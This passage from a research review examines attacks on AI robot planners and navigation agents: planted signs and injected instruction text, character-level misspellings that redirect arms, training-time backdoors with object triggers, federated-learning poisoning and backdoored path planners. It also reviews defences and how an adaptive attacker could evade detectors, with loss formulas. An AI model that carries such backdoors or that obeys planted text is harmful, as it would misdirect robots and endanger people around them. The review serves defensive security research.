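Attacks succeeded less often in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), which tested models that plan a robot arm's actions. Across 5,670 trials with 20 attacks, the success rates were 27.0% for GPT-4o, 29.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B. The attack texts had not been optimized for effectiveness, which probably explains part of the difference from Burbano and colleagues' results. Texts that impersonated an authority or used negation worked on all three models.

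The models' written reasoning mentioned the planted text in 99.9% of the successful attacks. This fits the explanation that signs work because models read them correctly and treat them as reliable. The reasons for failed attacks varied more. Gemini tended to reason explicitly about the text and reject it, while GPT-4o tended not to detect it. A larger or better-placed sign may therefore overcome GPT-4o's resistance but might not overcome Gemini's.

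A sign can also disrupt a robot without changing its decision. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in a scene that makes a model reason for longer, so that the robot responds late. Counting wrong answers or measuring the robot's final position might not reveal this delay.

As of October 2026, no published experiment with signs appears to have used a model released in 2026. The newest models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL, date from 2025. Shahgir and colleagues tested 2026 models, but with faint patterns rather than readable text. Qwen3-VL's 5% might suggest that newer models are safer, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse than the older GPT-4o in the same trials and was misled about 60% of the time in Li and Chen's virtual scenes. Newer models could be better at judging who a sign is for, but they can probably also read smaller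 and more distant signs.

### Words added to the user's instruction

Some attackers may be able to change the robot's written instructions instead of its surroundings. *A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulation in which a robot controlled by GPT-4o was sent to find a red can. Some inserted instructions were obviously dangerous, such as an order to drive into a wall. Others sounded sensible but conflicted with the task, such as an order to turn aside when the robot saw its target.

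In *PINA*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) automated the search for harmful text to insert. They ran candidate texts on a simulated navigation agent and scored the damage to its route. They also used a separate language model to measure how much each text changed its predictions and which words had the most influence. These results guided the next version of the text. They developed the text on NavGPT with GPT-3.5, then tried it on NavGPT with GPT-4 and on a route-planning system for outdoor drones.

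*PINA* reports attack success rates of 75% for both versions of NavGPT and 100% for the outdoor system. It counts an attack as successful if the agent's mission fails, so these rates measure disruption. The paper's introduction warns of agents "pursuing attacker-specified goals", but the attacker did not choose a destination in the experiments.

The 75% figure is hard to interpret even as evidence of disruption. With GPT-3.5, NavGPT's SPL was only 14.3 out of 100 without the attack and 3.56 with it. If the attack had turned successes into failures on 75% of the episodes, those successes would have had an average SPL of at most 14.3/0.75, or about 19, which means that the agent had typically walked more than five times the shortest distance. More likely, many of the failed episodes would have failed anyway, or the two figures come from different sets of episodes. Liu and colleagues define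 failure using a threshold based on the variation in SPL, but don't explain how they applied it to individual runs.

The number of scored episodes also seems small. The paper reports using 100 R2R instructions to develop the text but not how many were used to test it. In the main comparison, every success rate for NavGPT is a multiple of 1/16, allowing for rounding, which suggests 16 episodes. In that case, 75% is 12 out of 16, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 93%. The best simple attack, which combined several standard ways of overriding instructions, reached 50%, or 8 out of 16. Two results from a later test of the method's components aren't multiples of 1/16, so the number of episodes may have varied.

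The outdoor percentages for the simpler attacks match fractions such as 22 out of 29, 11 out of 13 and 16 out of 19, so each attack may have had a different number of test flights. Liu and colleagues counted any deviation from the correct flight as a complete failure, which makes the 100% easier to reach than it sounds. Still, the average nDTW fell from 1.00 to 0.01, so the attacked flights had almost nothing in common with the intended routes.

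### One misspelled destination

Users can easily spot inserted orders. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) found that much smaller changes can redirect a robot arm. In their main example, the user asks the arm to put a bowl on the stove. When "stove" is slightly misspelled, the arm puts the bowl on a plate, which the instruction doesn't mention.

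To find such changes, they first run the model with the original instruction and with one that openly asks for the attacker's target. They then try small alterations to the original, looking for one that makes the arm move as if it had received the target instruction. The altered text must still read as the original request, without naming the target or telling the arm to disregard anything. They test promising candidates over a complete movement in the simulator, because an early change in the arm's position changes the camera images it receives later. The search adds those images to its comparisons and continues.

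An attack counts as successful only if the arm fails at the original task and reaches the attacker's target. Success rates on nine models ranged from 82.8% to 97.5%, and the attacks typically changed only two to five characters. When the arm failed at the original task, it nearly always reached the attacker's target instead. OpenVLA, for example, failed at the original task in 94.6% of cases and reached the attacker's target in 93.2%. These rates cover only scenes in which the model could complete both tasks when given plain instructions. The altered instructions also worked on a physical arm, where success at the original task fell sharply.

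Puthumanaillam and colleagues then looked for the cause inside one of the models, π0.5. They gave it the misspelled instruction and replaced its internal values, one piece of text and one layer at a time, with those from the correct instruction. Restoring the values for the destination word made the arm's first movements stop resembling the attacker's task, while restoring those for words such as "put" or "bowl" had little effect. The misspelling therefore seems to change the model's representation of the destination, much as an altered map photo in LM-Nav changes the embedding that the planner uses. This is good evidence of a cause because they changed the representation and observed the result, but it comes from one model, one example and the start of the movement. In a separate test, they showed that the attacked model's outputs stayed close to the attacker's task for most of the movement.

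Some of this should apply to navigation. HAMT, MapGPT and Robostral Navigate also reuse the instruction at every decision, and a wrong turn changes what they see next. A distorted representation of "the second door" could therefore keep affecting the route long after the first mistake.

The high success rates are less likely to carry over to navigation, which Puthumanaillam and colleagues warn may be different. The arm's alternative target was nearby, and the model could already reach it. A navigation agent's destination is often out of sight and several decisions away. Its instruction is also usually longer, so the other landmarks might keep the agent on course despite one misspelling. LM-Nav uses the instruction only once, to extract landmarks, and GPT-3 might correct the spelling before CLIP receives the landmark's name.

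As with map photos, an attacker who can change the instruction has simpler options, so a misspelling is useful mainly if a person or a filter checks the text but lets typing errors through. A user's accidental typing error would be much less likely to lead to a particular target, because the search had to test many alterations to find ones that did. Nobody appears to have made similar small changes to a navigation agent's instructions and measured how closely it follows the attacker's route.

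## Can a harmful response be planted during training?

An altered sofa or a printed sign has to mislead a model that was trained in good faith. An attacker who can interfere with the training can instead plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A navigation agent with a backdoor might follow its instructions normally in every test building, but stop as soon as it sees a particular yoga ball. Researchers have trained such agents in simulators with little loss of ordinary performance.

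To attack an unmodified agent, Yang and colleagues had to compute new colours for each object, and the recoloured objects looked odd. With a backdoor, the attacker does most of the work before the robot reaches its owner. The trigger can be an ordinary object, so searching the building for strange patterns wouldn't reveal it. But the attacker needs some control over the training, which most people who could place the trigger don't have.

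### Linking a yoga ball to the stop action

He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Everyday Object Meets Vision-and-Language Navigation Agent via Backdoor*, developed a method called IPR Backdoor, named after the three kinds of training it alters: imitation learning, pretraining and reinforcement learning. They assume that the attacker has a photo of the trigger object, controls all of the training, and then uploads the finished agent for others to download. They pasted the photo at random positions in images from 61 training buildings, altering 20% of the data in each batch.

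In imitation learning, an agent learns to copy the correct action at each step. He et al. changed the correct action to "stop" wherever the pasted object appeared. A HAMT agent trained this way with a yoga ball stopped 75% of the times it saw the ball. They blame the image encoder for the attack's failures, because its embeddings of scenes with the ball were mixed in with those of ordinary scenes.

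They therefore retrained the encoder first, so that scenes with the ball would have embeddings close to that of the word "Stop". This used two losses:

anchor loss = 1 − cos(scene with the ball, the word "Stop")

consistency loss = 1 − cos(clean scene in the new encoder, same scene in the original encoder)

Islam and colleagues changed a photo until its embedding matched a phrase, whereas here the photo stays the same and training changes the encoder. With the anchor loss alone, the encoder placed the embeddings of almost all scenes close to that of "Stop", so the agent could no longer tell which scenes contained the ball. The consistency loss prevents this by keeping the embeddings of clean scenes where they were.

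HAMT then improves through reinforcement learning, in which it tries routes and receives rewards for navigating well. The normal reward weakened the backdoor, so He and colleagues added a reward for stopping at the ball and a penalty for carrying on.

| Training | Success on normal instructions | Stops on seeing the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Normal imitation learning | 56.09% | – |
| Stop labels | 57.34% | 75% |
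| Stop labels and anchor loss | 40.05% | 2% |
| Stop labels and both losses | 56.04% | 100% |
| Stop labels, both losses and the normal reward | 66.52% | 73% |
| Stop labels, both losses and the altered reward | 66.18% | 100% |

### What the 100% covers

He and colleagues tested HAMT and another agent, RecBert, with a yoga ball, a wall painting and a door. With the full method, both agents stopped 100% of the time for all three objects. On normal instructions, their success rates stayed within about one percentage point of agents without a backdoor.

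One exception is HAMT with the yoga-ball backdoor. Its average distance from the goal rose from 3.70 m to 5.85 m, although its success rate hardly changed. If the successful runs ended as close to the goal as before, the failed ones must have ended about 6 m further away on average. The 5.85 m figure may be a misprint, since the other two objects gave about 3.8 m. If it is correct, someone comparing only success rates would miss a sign of tampering.

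He and colleagues describe these as tests in "physical space", but no robot moved through a room. The objects were already in the buildings when the Matterport3D scans were made, so the agents saw them in real photos, at natural sizes and angles. This is a better test than pasting in a picture, but it was small. People wrote 12 of the 52 instructions in the yoga-ball test, and ChatGPT produced the rest by rewording. R2R has three instructions per route, so the 12 probably cover only four routes. The simulator also moved the agents along the correct route to make sure they encountered the object.

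In a more varied test, with the ball pasted into 99 other routes, HAMT stopped 97% of the time. In the scanned building, it stopped every time, even when the instruction stressed walking past the ball or when He and colleagues changed the images' hue, brightness, contrast or saturation. With only 5% of the training data altered, the stopping rate was still 94% after reinforcement learning.

These tests used the object shown in the attacker's photo, and He and colleagues don't report how often the agents stopped at similar ones. A backdoor that any yoga ball could trigger would be convenient for an attacker, but an agent that stopped at every door would soon attract attention. In *BEAT*, Zhan and colleagues (2026) attacked simulated household agents built on vision-language models and measured false alarms, the share of scenes without the trigger in which the backdoor activates.

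*BEAT* also makes the agent do more than stop. In one test, when the agent sees a vase, it picks it up and drops it on the floor. An attempt counts as successful if the attacker's goal is met at the end of the run, and success rates reached 80%. A backdoor can thus start a series of actions, although this one ends at the trigger object and doesn't lead the agent to a distant destination.

### Triggers that mark out a route

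In federated learning, several parties train one model together without sharing their data. Each party, called a client, trains a copy on its own data and sends the updated model to a server, which combines the updates. This could suit household robots, because images of people's homes would stay private. However, the server can't check which images a client used.

Zhang, Di and colleagues (2022), in *Navigation as Attackers Wish?*, planted a backdoor in VLN agents through federated learning. They treated 61 buildings as separate clients, with 12 taking part in each training round. Five of the 61 were malicious, or about one per round on average. At about 30% of steps, the malicious clients added a fixed pattern of random noise to one of the agent's views and trained the agent to move in that direction, regardless of the instruction. In principle, an attacker could then place the pattern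 at several points to mark out a route.

The table shows results in buildings that were new to the agents. The last two columns give the attack success rate, which is how often the agent went towards a trigger, as a share of the steps where there was one.

| Agent and dataset | Success on normal instructions, no attack | Success on normal instructions, after attack | Goes towards trigger, no attack | Goes towards trigger, after attack |
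|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop, R2R | 46.5% | 46.5% | 5% | 68% |
| CLIP-ViL, R2R | 53.4% | 52.2% | 5% | 85% |
| EnvDrop, RxR | 33.5% | 33.2% | 8% | 66% |
| CLIP-ViL, RxR | 39.4% | 38.4% | 9% | 73% |

Zhang and colleagues claim that attackers can steer the agent as they wish, but these rates measure control over single steps, not whether the agent reaches a chosen destination. If the steps were independent, an agent that follows 85% of triggers would follow five in a row 44% of the time, and one that follows 68% would do so 15% of the time. The agent would also have to stop in the right place, which the malicious training didn't teach.

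The noise pattern was also as large as the view and existed only in the image files. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be practical, because a real object looks different from each viewpoint. The yoga ball results suggest that an agent can learn to recognize a real trigger from several angles, but in that test the agent only had to stop.

The server can't easily spot the poisoned updates because honest clients' updates also vary from home to home. Several standard methods for filtering out suspicious updates made the attack more successful. One raised the attack's success rate for CLIP-ViL on R2R from 85% to 94%, probably because it discarded honest clients and gave the malicious ones more weight. Zhang and colleagues' own filter lowered it to 76%. When ten or more clients were malicious, the attack succeeded almost every time against the defences tested.

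### Planting a destination in a path planner

Some robots plan their paths with a neural network that receives a map, a starting point and a goal, but no instruction in words. In *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2024) planted backdoors in these planners. The backdoors send the path through a chosen area, trap the robot in one, make it visit one of two pairs of areas, or waste its energy by sending it back and forth.

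They express each aim as a score for the path. To send the robot through an area, for example, the score has to be positive if at least one point on the path lies inside it during a set period. To trap the robot, every point during that period has to lie inside. Training then minimizes

loss = error on clean maps − λ × score of the path planned on a map with the trigger

where λ determines how much the attacker's aim counts. An attacker who can't change the loss can instead compute paths that achieve the aim and add them to the training data, with the trigger drawn on their maps. Poisoning 5% of the data was enough.

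The trigger was a small shape on the map, such as a white square in one corner. When the trigger was present on maps the planners had not seen before, between 94% and 99% of paths achieved the attacker's aim, averaged over the four aims. Without the trigger, the backdoored planners' paths were at most about 3% longer than those of normal planners.

Xiong and Jagannathan separately tested sending the robot through a chosen area on maps made from aerial images, and 97% to 99% of the planned paths entered the area. This redirection rate is far higher than anyone has shown for altered objects and VLN agents. However, it includes paths that enter the area and leave again, and the planner has the whole map from the start, unlike HAMT. A VLN system that uses a learned planner for part of its route might inherit such a backdoor, but Xiong and Jagannathan didn't test this.

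### How a backdoor could reach a robot

Few attackers could take over a robot company's own training, but many companies use models, data or computing services from others. Xiong and Jagannathan note that people can publish models on platforms such as Hugging Face without an audit, so a company could plausibly acquire a backdoor by downloading one. The agent described by He and colleagues fits this case because the attacker trains all of it.

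It is less clear what would happen if a developer downloaded only the poisoned image encoder and trained the rest of the agent on clean data. He and colleagues used stop labels in every version they tested, so they never tested the encoder's effect alone. An agent might learn to stop at the ball because the encoder represents the ball much like the word "Stop". But this resemblance never appears in the agent's clean training images, so it might also learn nothing from it.

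Shared datasets are another possible route. Bühler and Schutera (2026) tested this on a real robot in *!Imperio, smolVLA* by poisoning the training data of SmolVLA, an open model for robot arms. They report that a few poisoned samples can plant a backdoor that disables the robot on command in a pick-and-place task. They also point out that open-source robotics relies heavily on trusting community contributions. Their trigger is a word in the instruction, so the test doesn't show that an object in the scene would also work.

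Data poisoning can also fail in an obvious way. *BadVLA* (2025) tested training data that paired images containing a trigger with random arm movements. The resulting model failed every task even without the trigger, so a developer would have noticed the problem immediately.

BadVLA's attack assumes that a company pays someone else to train its model, so a dishonest provider can change the training method as well as the data. The attack first trains the part of the model that processes images to give images with the trigger very different embeddings from those without it, then trains the rest on clean data. When the trigger was a red mug, OpenVLA succeeded in at least 95% of attempts without the mug and at most 5% with it, in each of four sets of simulated tasks. The attack disrupts the task but doesn't choose what the arm does instead. It shows what a training provider could do, but isn't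 evidence that any has done it.

### Does further training remove a backdoor?

Developers often fine-tune a downloaded model, which means training it further on their own data. Xiong and Jagannathan found that most of their path-planner backdoors and several in robot arms survived fine-tuning on clean data.

*Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes a backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning, planted only in the parts of a robot-arm model that change least during that process. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tests a backdoor made by poisoning 1% of the training data. The table gives attack success rates before and after fine-tuning on clean data. Definitions of success vary, so the rates are not directly comparable across rows.

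| Backdoor | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Path planners, Xiong and Jagannathan | 96–99% (average of four aims) | 85–92% (one aim) |
| Robot arm, *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* | 86.4% | 73.4% |
| BadVLA, in its developers' tests | 97–100% | 91–98% |
| BadVLA, in tests for *Inject Once Survive Later* | – | 32–39% |
| *Inject Once Survive Later* | – | 92–95% in simulation, 80% on real tasks |

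The two sets of results for BadVLA disagree sharply, possibly because the backdoor is in the image-processing part of the model. If BadVLA's developers left that part unchanged during fine-tuning and the later tests changed it, the backdoor would survive only in the developers' tests. The drop in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* may also overstate how much of the backdoor disappeared, because fine-tuning made the arm slightly worse at its normal tasks too.

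Some backdoors are difficult to plant. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) tried four earlier attacks on SmolVLA in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*. One, BadVLA, succeeded on 82% of test images from a pick-and-place task but only 38% from a sorting task, and another, SilentDrift, never succeeded. Their tests used recorded images instead of complete robot runs, and a different model from the one in BadVLA's main tests, so this isn't an exact replication. Still, an attacker couldn't count on getting the published success rates with another model.

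For VLN, the closest evidence is the fall from 100% to 73% when HAMT continued training with the normal reward. That training may have included scenes with the yoga ball, in which case the normal reward would often have discouraged the agent from stopping there. A developer's clean data would contain no such scenes, so the backdoor might fade more slowly. He et al. don't report testing this by fine-tuning a finished agent on clean data.

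## Which defences work, and against whom were they tested?

No single defence protects a navigation system against every kind of attack, and further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. The best-measured results are for defences against faint patterns in image files and misleading text, mostly from tests on single images. Hardly anyone has tested a defended navigation agent against an attacker who knew about the defence.

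### Testing a map photo with faint noise

Islam and colleagues proposed a detector for the altered photos they had planted in LM-Nav's map. The detector adds faint random noise to a photo and flags the photo if its CLIP embedding moves unusually far.

To test the detector, the researchers altered both photos of all 278 places on LM-Nav's large map so that each matched a landmark that wasn't there. The detector had to tell altered places from original ones in a set with equal numbers of both. It was right 96.3% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of altered places it found with the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.961.

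The detector's noise had a standard deviation of only 10⁻⁵. If colour values ran from 0 to 1, that is about 0.003 of a brightness level on the usual 0–255 scale. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so saving an altered photo as one would change it far more than the noise does. If altered photos are really sensitive to noise this small, saving them might weaken the attack. Islam and colleagues don't report whether the attack or the detector still worked after saving. They also seem to have chosen the noise level and the alarm threshold on the same map they used for the test, and they warn that the useful range of noise may differ between datasets.

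### How many alarms would be real?

On a real map, altered photos would be much rarer than in a balanced test. If 100 photos out of 10,000 are altered, a detector with a 3.7% error rate on both altered and clean photos finds 96 of the altered ones but also flags 366 clean ones, so only 21% of its 462 alarms are correct.

The two error rates probably weren't equal, though. On a balanced set, an F1 score lower than the accuracy means the detector missed altered places more often than it flagged clean ones. Allowing for rounding, the reported scores fit a detector that misses about 6% to 7.5% of altered places and flags at most 1.2% of clean ones. With rates of 6.5% and 1%, nearly half the alarms in the example would be real.

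The test was too small to settle the matter, because even with no false alarms on 278 clean places, the true rate could be about 1%. According to a review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), Carlini and Wagner recommended in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) that work on detectors report both error rates. Islam and colleagues report neither rate.

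False alarms would also be awkward to resolve. The operator can't tell a clean photo from an altered one by eye, so the practical response to an alarm is to take a new photo of the place.

### Can an attacker pass the test?

The detector relies on altered photos reacting more strongly to faint noise than clean ones do. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports the opposite. Its altered images reacted unusually little to faint noise, an effect it calls "false stability", and reacted more than clean images only when the noise was stronger. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) found the same pattern across eight image collections and concluded that stronger noise reliably separates clean images from altered ones, but faint noise doesn't.

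These results don't directly contradict those of Islam and colleagues, because both the noise and the attacks differed. The weakest noise in the false-stability tests was one brightness level, several hundred times stronger than theirs, and the images with false stability came from an attack that only tried to make CLIP choose a wrong label. Still, if an image's reaction to noise depends on how the attacker made it, a detector that flags only large movements could miss some kinds of altered image.

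An attacker who knew about the detector could also train against it, by minimizing

embedding mismatch + λ × average movement of the embedding under noise

where λ sets how much importance the attacker gives to passing the test. The attacker can estimate the average at each step by trying several random noise patterns. Nobody appears to have tried this on the LM-Nav detector.

Similar detectors have a poor record. Carlini and Wagner designed attacks for ten detection methods and broke all of them. Five methods gave no extra protection, three gave only a little, and two helped only on simple image datasets.

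Developers began to test their defences against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs to defeat a particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences in their 2020 paper, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Almost all the developers had run adaptive tests, yet Tramèr and colleagues defeated every defence, usually with a simpler attack than the developers had tried. One of the thirteen, from *The Odds are Odd* (2019), detects altered images by adding noise and measuring how the model's output changes.

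An attacker can evade many detectors by giving the altered image the same internal representation as a real photo of something else. Islam and colleagues' attack does something similar with the final embedding, but their detector still caught it. To evade that detector, an attacker would therefore also have to copy the photo's reaction to noise, which might require larger changes to the image.

A detector can hold up better as part of a larger defence. *Attack as Defense* (2021) detects altered images by attacking each image again, since a further attack usually changes the model's answer more easily if the image has already been altered. Its developers combined this detector with a second one and with a model trained on altered images. This reduced the success rate of attacks designed for the defence from 72% to 0% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos. But the developers ran these tests themselves,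 and Tramèr and colleagues showed how often such tests miss a simpler attack.

### Checking for matches that are too good

Another check would need less computation because it would use scores that LM-Nav already produces. Islam and colleagues aimed for a similarity of 0.75, nearly twice the usual maximum of about 0.4 for real photos. An operator could therefore measure the normal range on trusted photos and flag anything well above it. Nobody appears to have tested this on a navigation system, so its value is an inference.

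A limit on how high a photo can score would probably catch the published attack at its published settings. An attacker who knew about the limit could stay below it, but would lose some control over the route. Suppose the real hydrant's photo scores 0.28 and each extra move subtracts 0.1. An altered photo scoring 0.75 leads by 0.47, enough to offset four extra moves. If the limit is 0.40, the lead is at most 0.12, enough to offset only one. To send the robot further away, the attacker would also have to lower the real hydrant's score.

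The attacker could lower the altered photo's match score without triggering an alarm, because most photos on the map match poorly. The attacker could also make the altered photo match a real photo of a hydrant instead of the words "fire hydrant", which would probably give it a normal score. Lower scores might help the attacker by making the robot less likely to stop early at a fake landmark.

### Training the image encoder to resist

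Adversarial training is meant to remove the encoder's weakness. Throughout training, an attack algorithm searches for the small change to each photo that causes the largest error, and the encoder then learns to handle the changed photo correctly.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes two ways to do this for CLIP. TeCoA teaches the encoder to match each altered photo with the right caption from a list of categories, but tends to fit that list too closely. FARE uses no captions and instead minimizes

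max over δ of ‖f_new(x + δ) − f_original(x)‖²

where x is a photo, δ is a small change to it, and f is the encoder. In other words, even the worst small change should leave the embedding close to where the original encoder put the clean photo. Embedding matching works only if a small change can move the embedding a long way, so FARE opposes exactly what the attack on LM-Nav needs.

Because FARE leaves the embeddings of ordinary photos nearly unchanged, the new encoder can often replace the old one without retraining the language model behind it. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports training a CLIP encoder once, rather than separately for each task, and putting it into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images.

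Adversarial training doesn't guarantee resistance, because the attack used in training finds only some of the harmful changes. Tramèr and colleagues found that a model trained against a weak attack doesn't resist stronger ones. The training also covers only changes up to a chosen size, usually a few brightness levels, so it gives no reason to expect resistance to a sofa recoloured by up to 77 levels, or to a misleading sign that the model reads correctly.

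Making an image encoder resistant to manipulated inputs usually makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary photos. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) still describes this trade-off and aims to improve it rather than remove it. The loss of accuracy matters for LM-Nav, which relies on small differences in similarity to tell landmarks apart. A robust encoder could therefore cause more wrong turns in daily use while protecting against a rare attack. Nobody appears to have measured either wrong turns or successful attacks in LM-Nav with a robust encoder.

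The text encoder needs its own training. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tested CLIP on sorting news articles by topic while an attacker changed one character. Training the text encoder raised accuracy under attack from 44.5% to 63.3%. That might help a system like LM-Nav handle a misspelled landmark, but more than a third of the articles were still misclassified. The misspellings that redirected robot arms also typically changed two to five characters, more than this test allowed.

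Combining defences can also backfire. *Beyond False Stability* found that adversarial training makes clean and altered images react more similarly to noise, which weakens noise-based defences. An operator who installed an adversarially trained encoder would have to recalibrate any noise-based detector, and the detector might no longer work.

### Cleaning the image instead

Some defences leave the model unchanged and correct each image as it arrives. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) notes growing interest in these methods, which avoid retraining. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* uses a counterattack, a second computed pattern that pushes the image's embedding away from where the attacker put it. This can harm clean images, so the method applies the full counterattack only to images whose embeddings change suspiciously little when faint noise is added. *ATAC* (2025) points out that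 moving away from the attacker's target doesn't necessarily bring the embedding closer to the right answer. It relies on ordinary edits such as flips and rotations, because these often disrupt computed patterns.

Simple image compression can be an effective defence. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues attacked an image-editing agent built on Qwen2.5-VL, with full access to the model. They added noise that changed each colour value by at most 16 levels, which made the agent follow a misleading instruction 94% of the time. JPEG compression reduced this to 3.6%, and rounding each colour value to one of 16 levels reduced it to 2.9%.

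Noise designed to survive JPEG compression succeeded 8% of the time after compression. But to survive compression, this attack only encouraged the image to look the same before and after, and didn't optimize the agent's response to the compressed image. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the whole process, including any compression. A common way to do this is to treat the compression as if it changed nothing when computing gradients. An attack that included the compression in this way might succeed more often.

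JPEG compression mostly discards fine detail, so it would probably be less effective against the smooth haze that Li, Jiang and colleagues added to camera images.

### Training the navigation agent

A navigation agent makes a series of decisions, so training can also teach it to recover from a wrong one. In *Adversarial Reinforced Instruction Attacker for Robust Vision-Language Navigation*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent against an opponent that could, at each step, replace one object or place named in the instruction with another, such as "table" with "stairs". The opponent learned to make the agent navigate badly, while the agent learned to navigate well despite the changes and to identify the replaced word.

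After all the training stages, success in unseen R2R buildings rose from 48.0% to 53.2%, but this is weak evidence of protection. The 53.2% was measured on unaltered instructions, and Lin and colleagues don't report how the finished agent did under attack. The opponent reduced the original agent's success rate only slightly, to 46.6%. The finished agent also had much more ordinary training than the one it was compared with, and EnvDrop, an earlier agent with the same design, had already reached 52% without an opponent.

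*Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) tested recovery more directly by forcing agents to take their lowest-probability action at each of the first three steps, then letting them continue normally. SPL fell by 22.2 points for the comparison agent but by only 10.0 for an agent trained on more varied routes. Such an agent might recover from one wrong turn caused by a perturbation. But the interference in this test ended after three steps, while a recoloured sofa stays in view and a hazy lens affects the whole run. No published study appears to have trained a VLN agent against altered objects or haze and then attacked it again.

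### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to a given image, within certain limits, can alter the model's output. One way to get such a proof for printed patches is to take a vote among several of the model's predictions.

Suppose a model has to choose between going left and going straight on, using an image 224 pixels wide. It makes the choice 224 times, each time using only a vertical strip 19 pixels wide that starts at a different position. The choice with more votes wins. A patch 32 pixels wide can overlap at most 50 of the strips (32 + 19 − 1). Changing 50 votes can reduce the winner's lead by at most 100, so if the lead is larger than 100, no patch of this width can change the decision, whatever its pattern or position.

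A square patch of this width fills 2% of the image, about as much as an 18 cm patch does from 1 m away. A patch that filled 40% of the image would be 142 pixels wide and overlap 160 strips. The lead would then have to exceed 320 votes, but there are only 224. Methods of this kind therefore can't protect a robot against objects that fill as much of its view as the sofas that diverted HAMT.

The defence could greatly reduce ordinary performance, because each vote uses less than a tenth of the image and the model has to run 224 times per decision. The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time. If an agent could certify 80% of its decisions, and these were independent, it could certify all six decisions on a route only 26% of the time.

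A defence can issue a robustness certificate for a wrong decision on a manipulated image. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which causes this by making changes that are larger than the certified limit but still hard for people to see. Burbano and colleagues suggest that patch certificates might also work against misleading signs, but they didn't test this. No published certificate appears to cover a complete VLN route.

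### Telling genuine signs from planted ones

Making the robot ignore all text is the easiest way to stop planted signs from redirecting it, but Burbano and colleagues argue that this would remove much of the reason for using a vision-language model. They point to videos of autonomous vehicles struggling with road workers who direct traffic with signs. Accepting instructions only from verified people could work in a home, where the robot can know everyone authorised to give orders, but it fails on a public street, where a stranger's warning may be important.

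Chang and colleagues put both helpful and misleading text into images. One helpful text, for example, was a notice that a microwave was out of use. They counted a text as effective if the agent's plan moved closer to what the text called for than to what the user wanted.

The paper's own defence uses three model calls. The first lists all the text and symbols in the image, the second judges whether they are a legitimate warning or an attempt to change the task, and the third plans the action, following either the warning or the user's instruction. The table shows results for an image-editing agent running on GPT-4o, averaged over seven wordings of the text.

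| Defence | Misleading text followed | Helpful text followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 50% |
| Text-reading software | 2% | 30% |
| Text extraction by a vision-language model | 5% | 72% |
| Filter that removes all embedded instructions | 0% | 0% |
| Separate judge | 2% | 93% |

The filter stopped every attack, but an agent using it would also ignore a sign saying "road closed". The judge, which both lists the text and judges it, did much better overall. Asking the model only to list the text made some agents easier to mislead. For an agent running on Gemini, the rate at which attacks misled it rose from 5.5% to 36% with listing alone, but was 0.7% when the model also judged the text.

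These results are mostly about image editing, where a typical helpful text is a copyright notice. The household part of the study used 100 combinations of scene, task and text. For driving and drone landing, Chang and colleagues show only individual examples. In one, a "safe to land" sign on a roof with people on it misled the undefended model, but the judge rejected the sign. The extra model calls also add a delay that may be too long for a moving robot.

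With the judge, between 34% and 56% of white-box attacks using invisible noise still succeeded, far more than with JPEG compression. Chang and colleagues say their design has a certificate against bounded noise, but it evidently gave no useful protection against noise as strong as 16 levels. They argue that an attacker would have to deceive both the model that reads the text and the one that judges it, but they didn't test an attack designed to do this.

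The judge checks whether a sign's text makes sense as a warning but can't tell who put it up, so an attacker could plant a convincing one. A false "corridor closed" sign could stop a robot, and if there is only one other way round, the attacker could also determine the robot's route.

A stricter rule would let text make a robot more careful but never less. "Road closed" could still stop the robot, but "safe to land" couldn't overrule its other evidence about a roof. This rule would have blocked the false claim in Burbano and colleagues' drone test, though a false "road closed" message could still stop a robot. This is a design suggestion, and nobody appears to have tested it on a navigation agent.

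Reminding the model of its task is much simpler but helped little in the test by Liu and colleagues. They put a reminder before each instruction to NavGPT, then added harmful text as before. The attack success rate, which counted failed missions, fell from 75.00% to 68.80%. If the test used 16 episodes, as seems likely from most of the percentages, the difference is one episode. The agent's paths recovered more than the success rate did, with nDTW rising from 29.96 to 36.08, compared with 37.95 without an attack. SPL rose only from 3.56 to 5.49, far below the 14.30 without an attack.

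### Protecting the map, the model and the robot's movements

Other measures limit what an attacker can reach, or what the robot can do after a bad decision. They don't depend on the vision-language model getting the right answer. The table matches each defence to the kind of attacker access it addresses and separates measured results from design arguments.

| Defence | Attacker access it addresses | Evidence of protection |
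|---|---|---|
| Noise detector | Stored map | Measured: 96.3% accuracy against an attacker unaware of it |
| Limit on similarity scores | Stored map | Design argument |
| JPEG compression | Stored map, camera stream | Measured: 94% to 3.6%, on an image-editing agent |
| Robust image encoder | Stored map, camera stream | Measured on image tasks, not on routes |
| Patch certificate | Small printed patches | Proof for single decisions, not for routes |
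| Separate judge for text | Visible text | Measured: 14% to 2%, mostly outside navigation |
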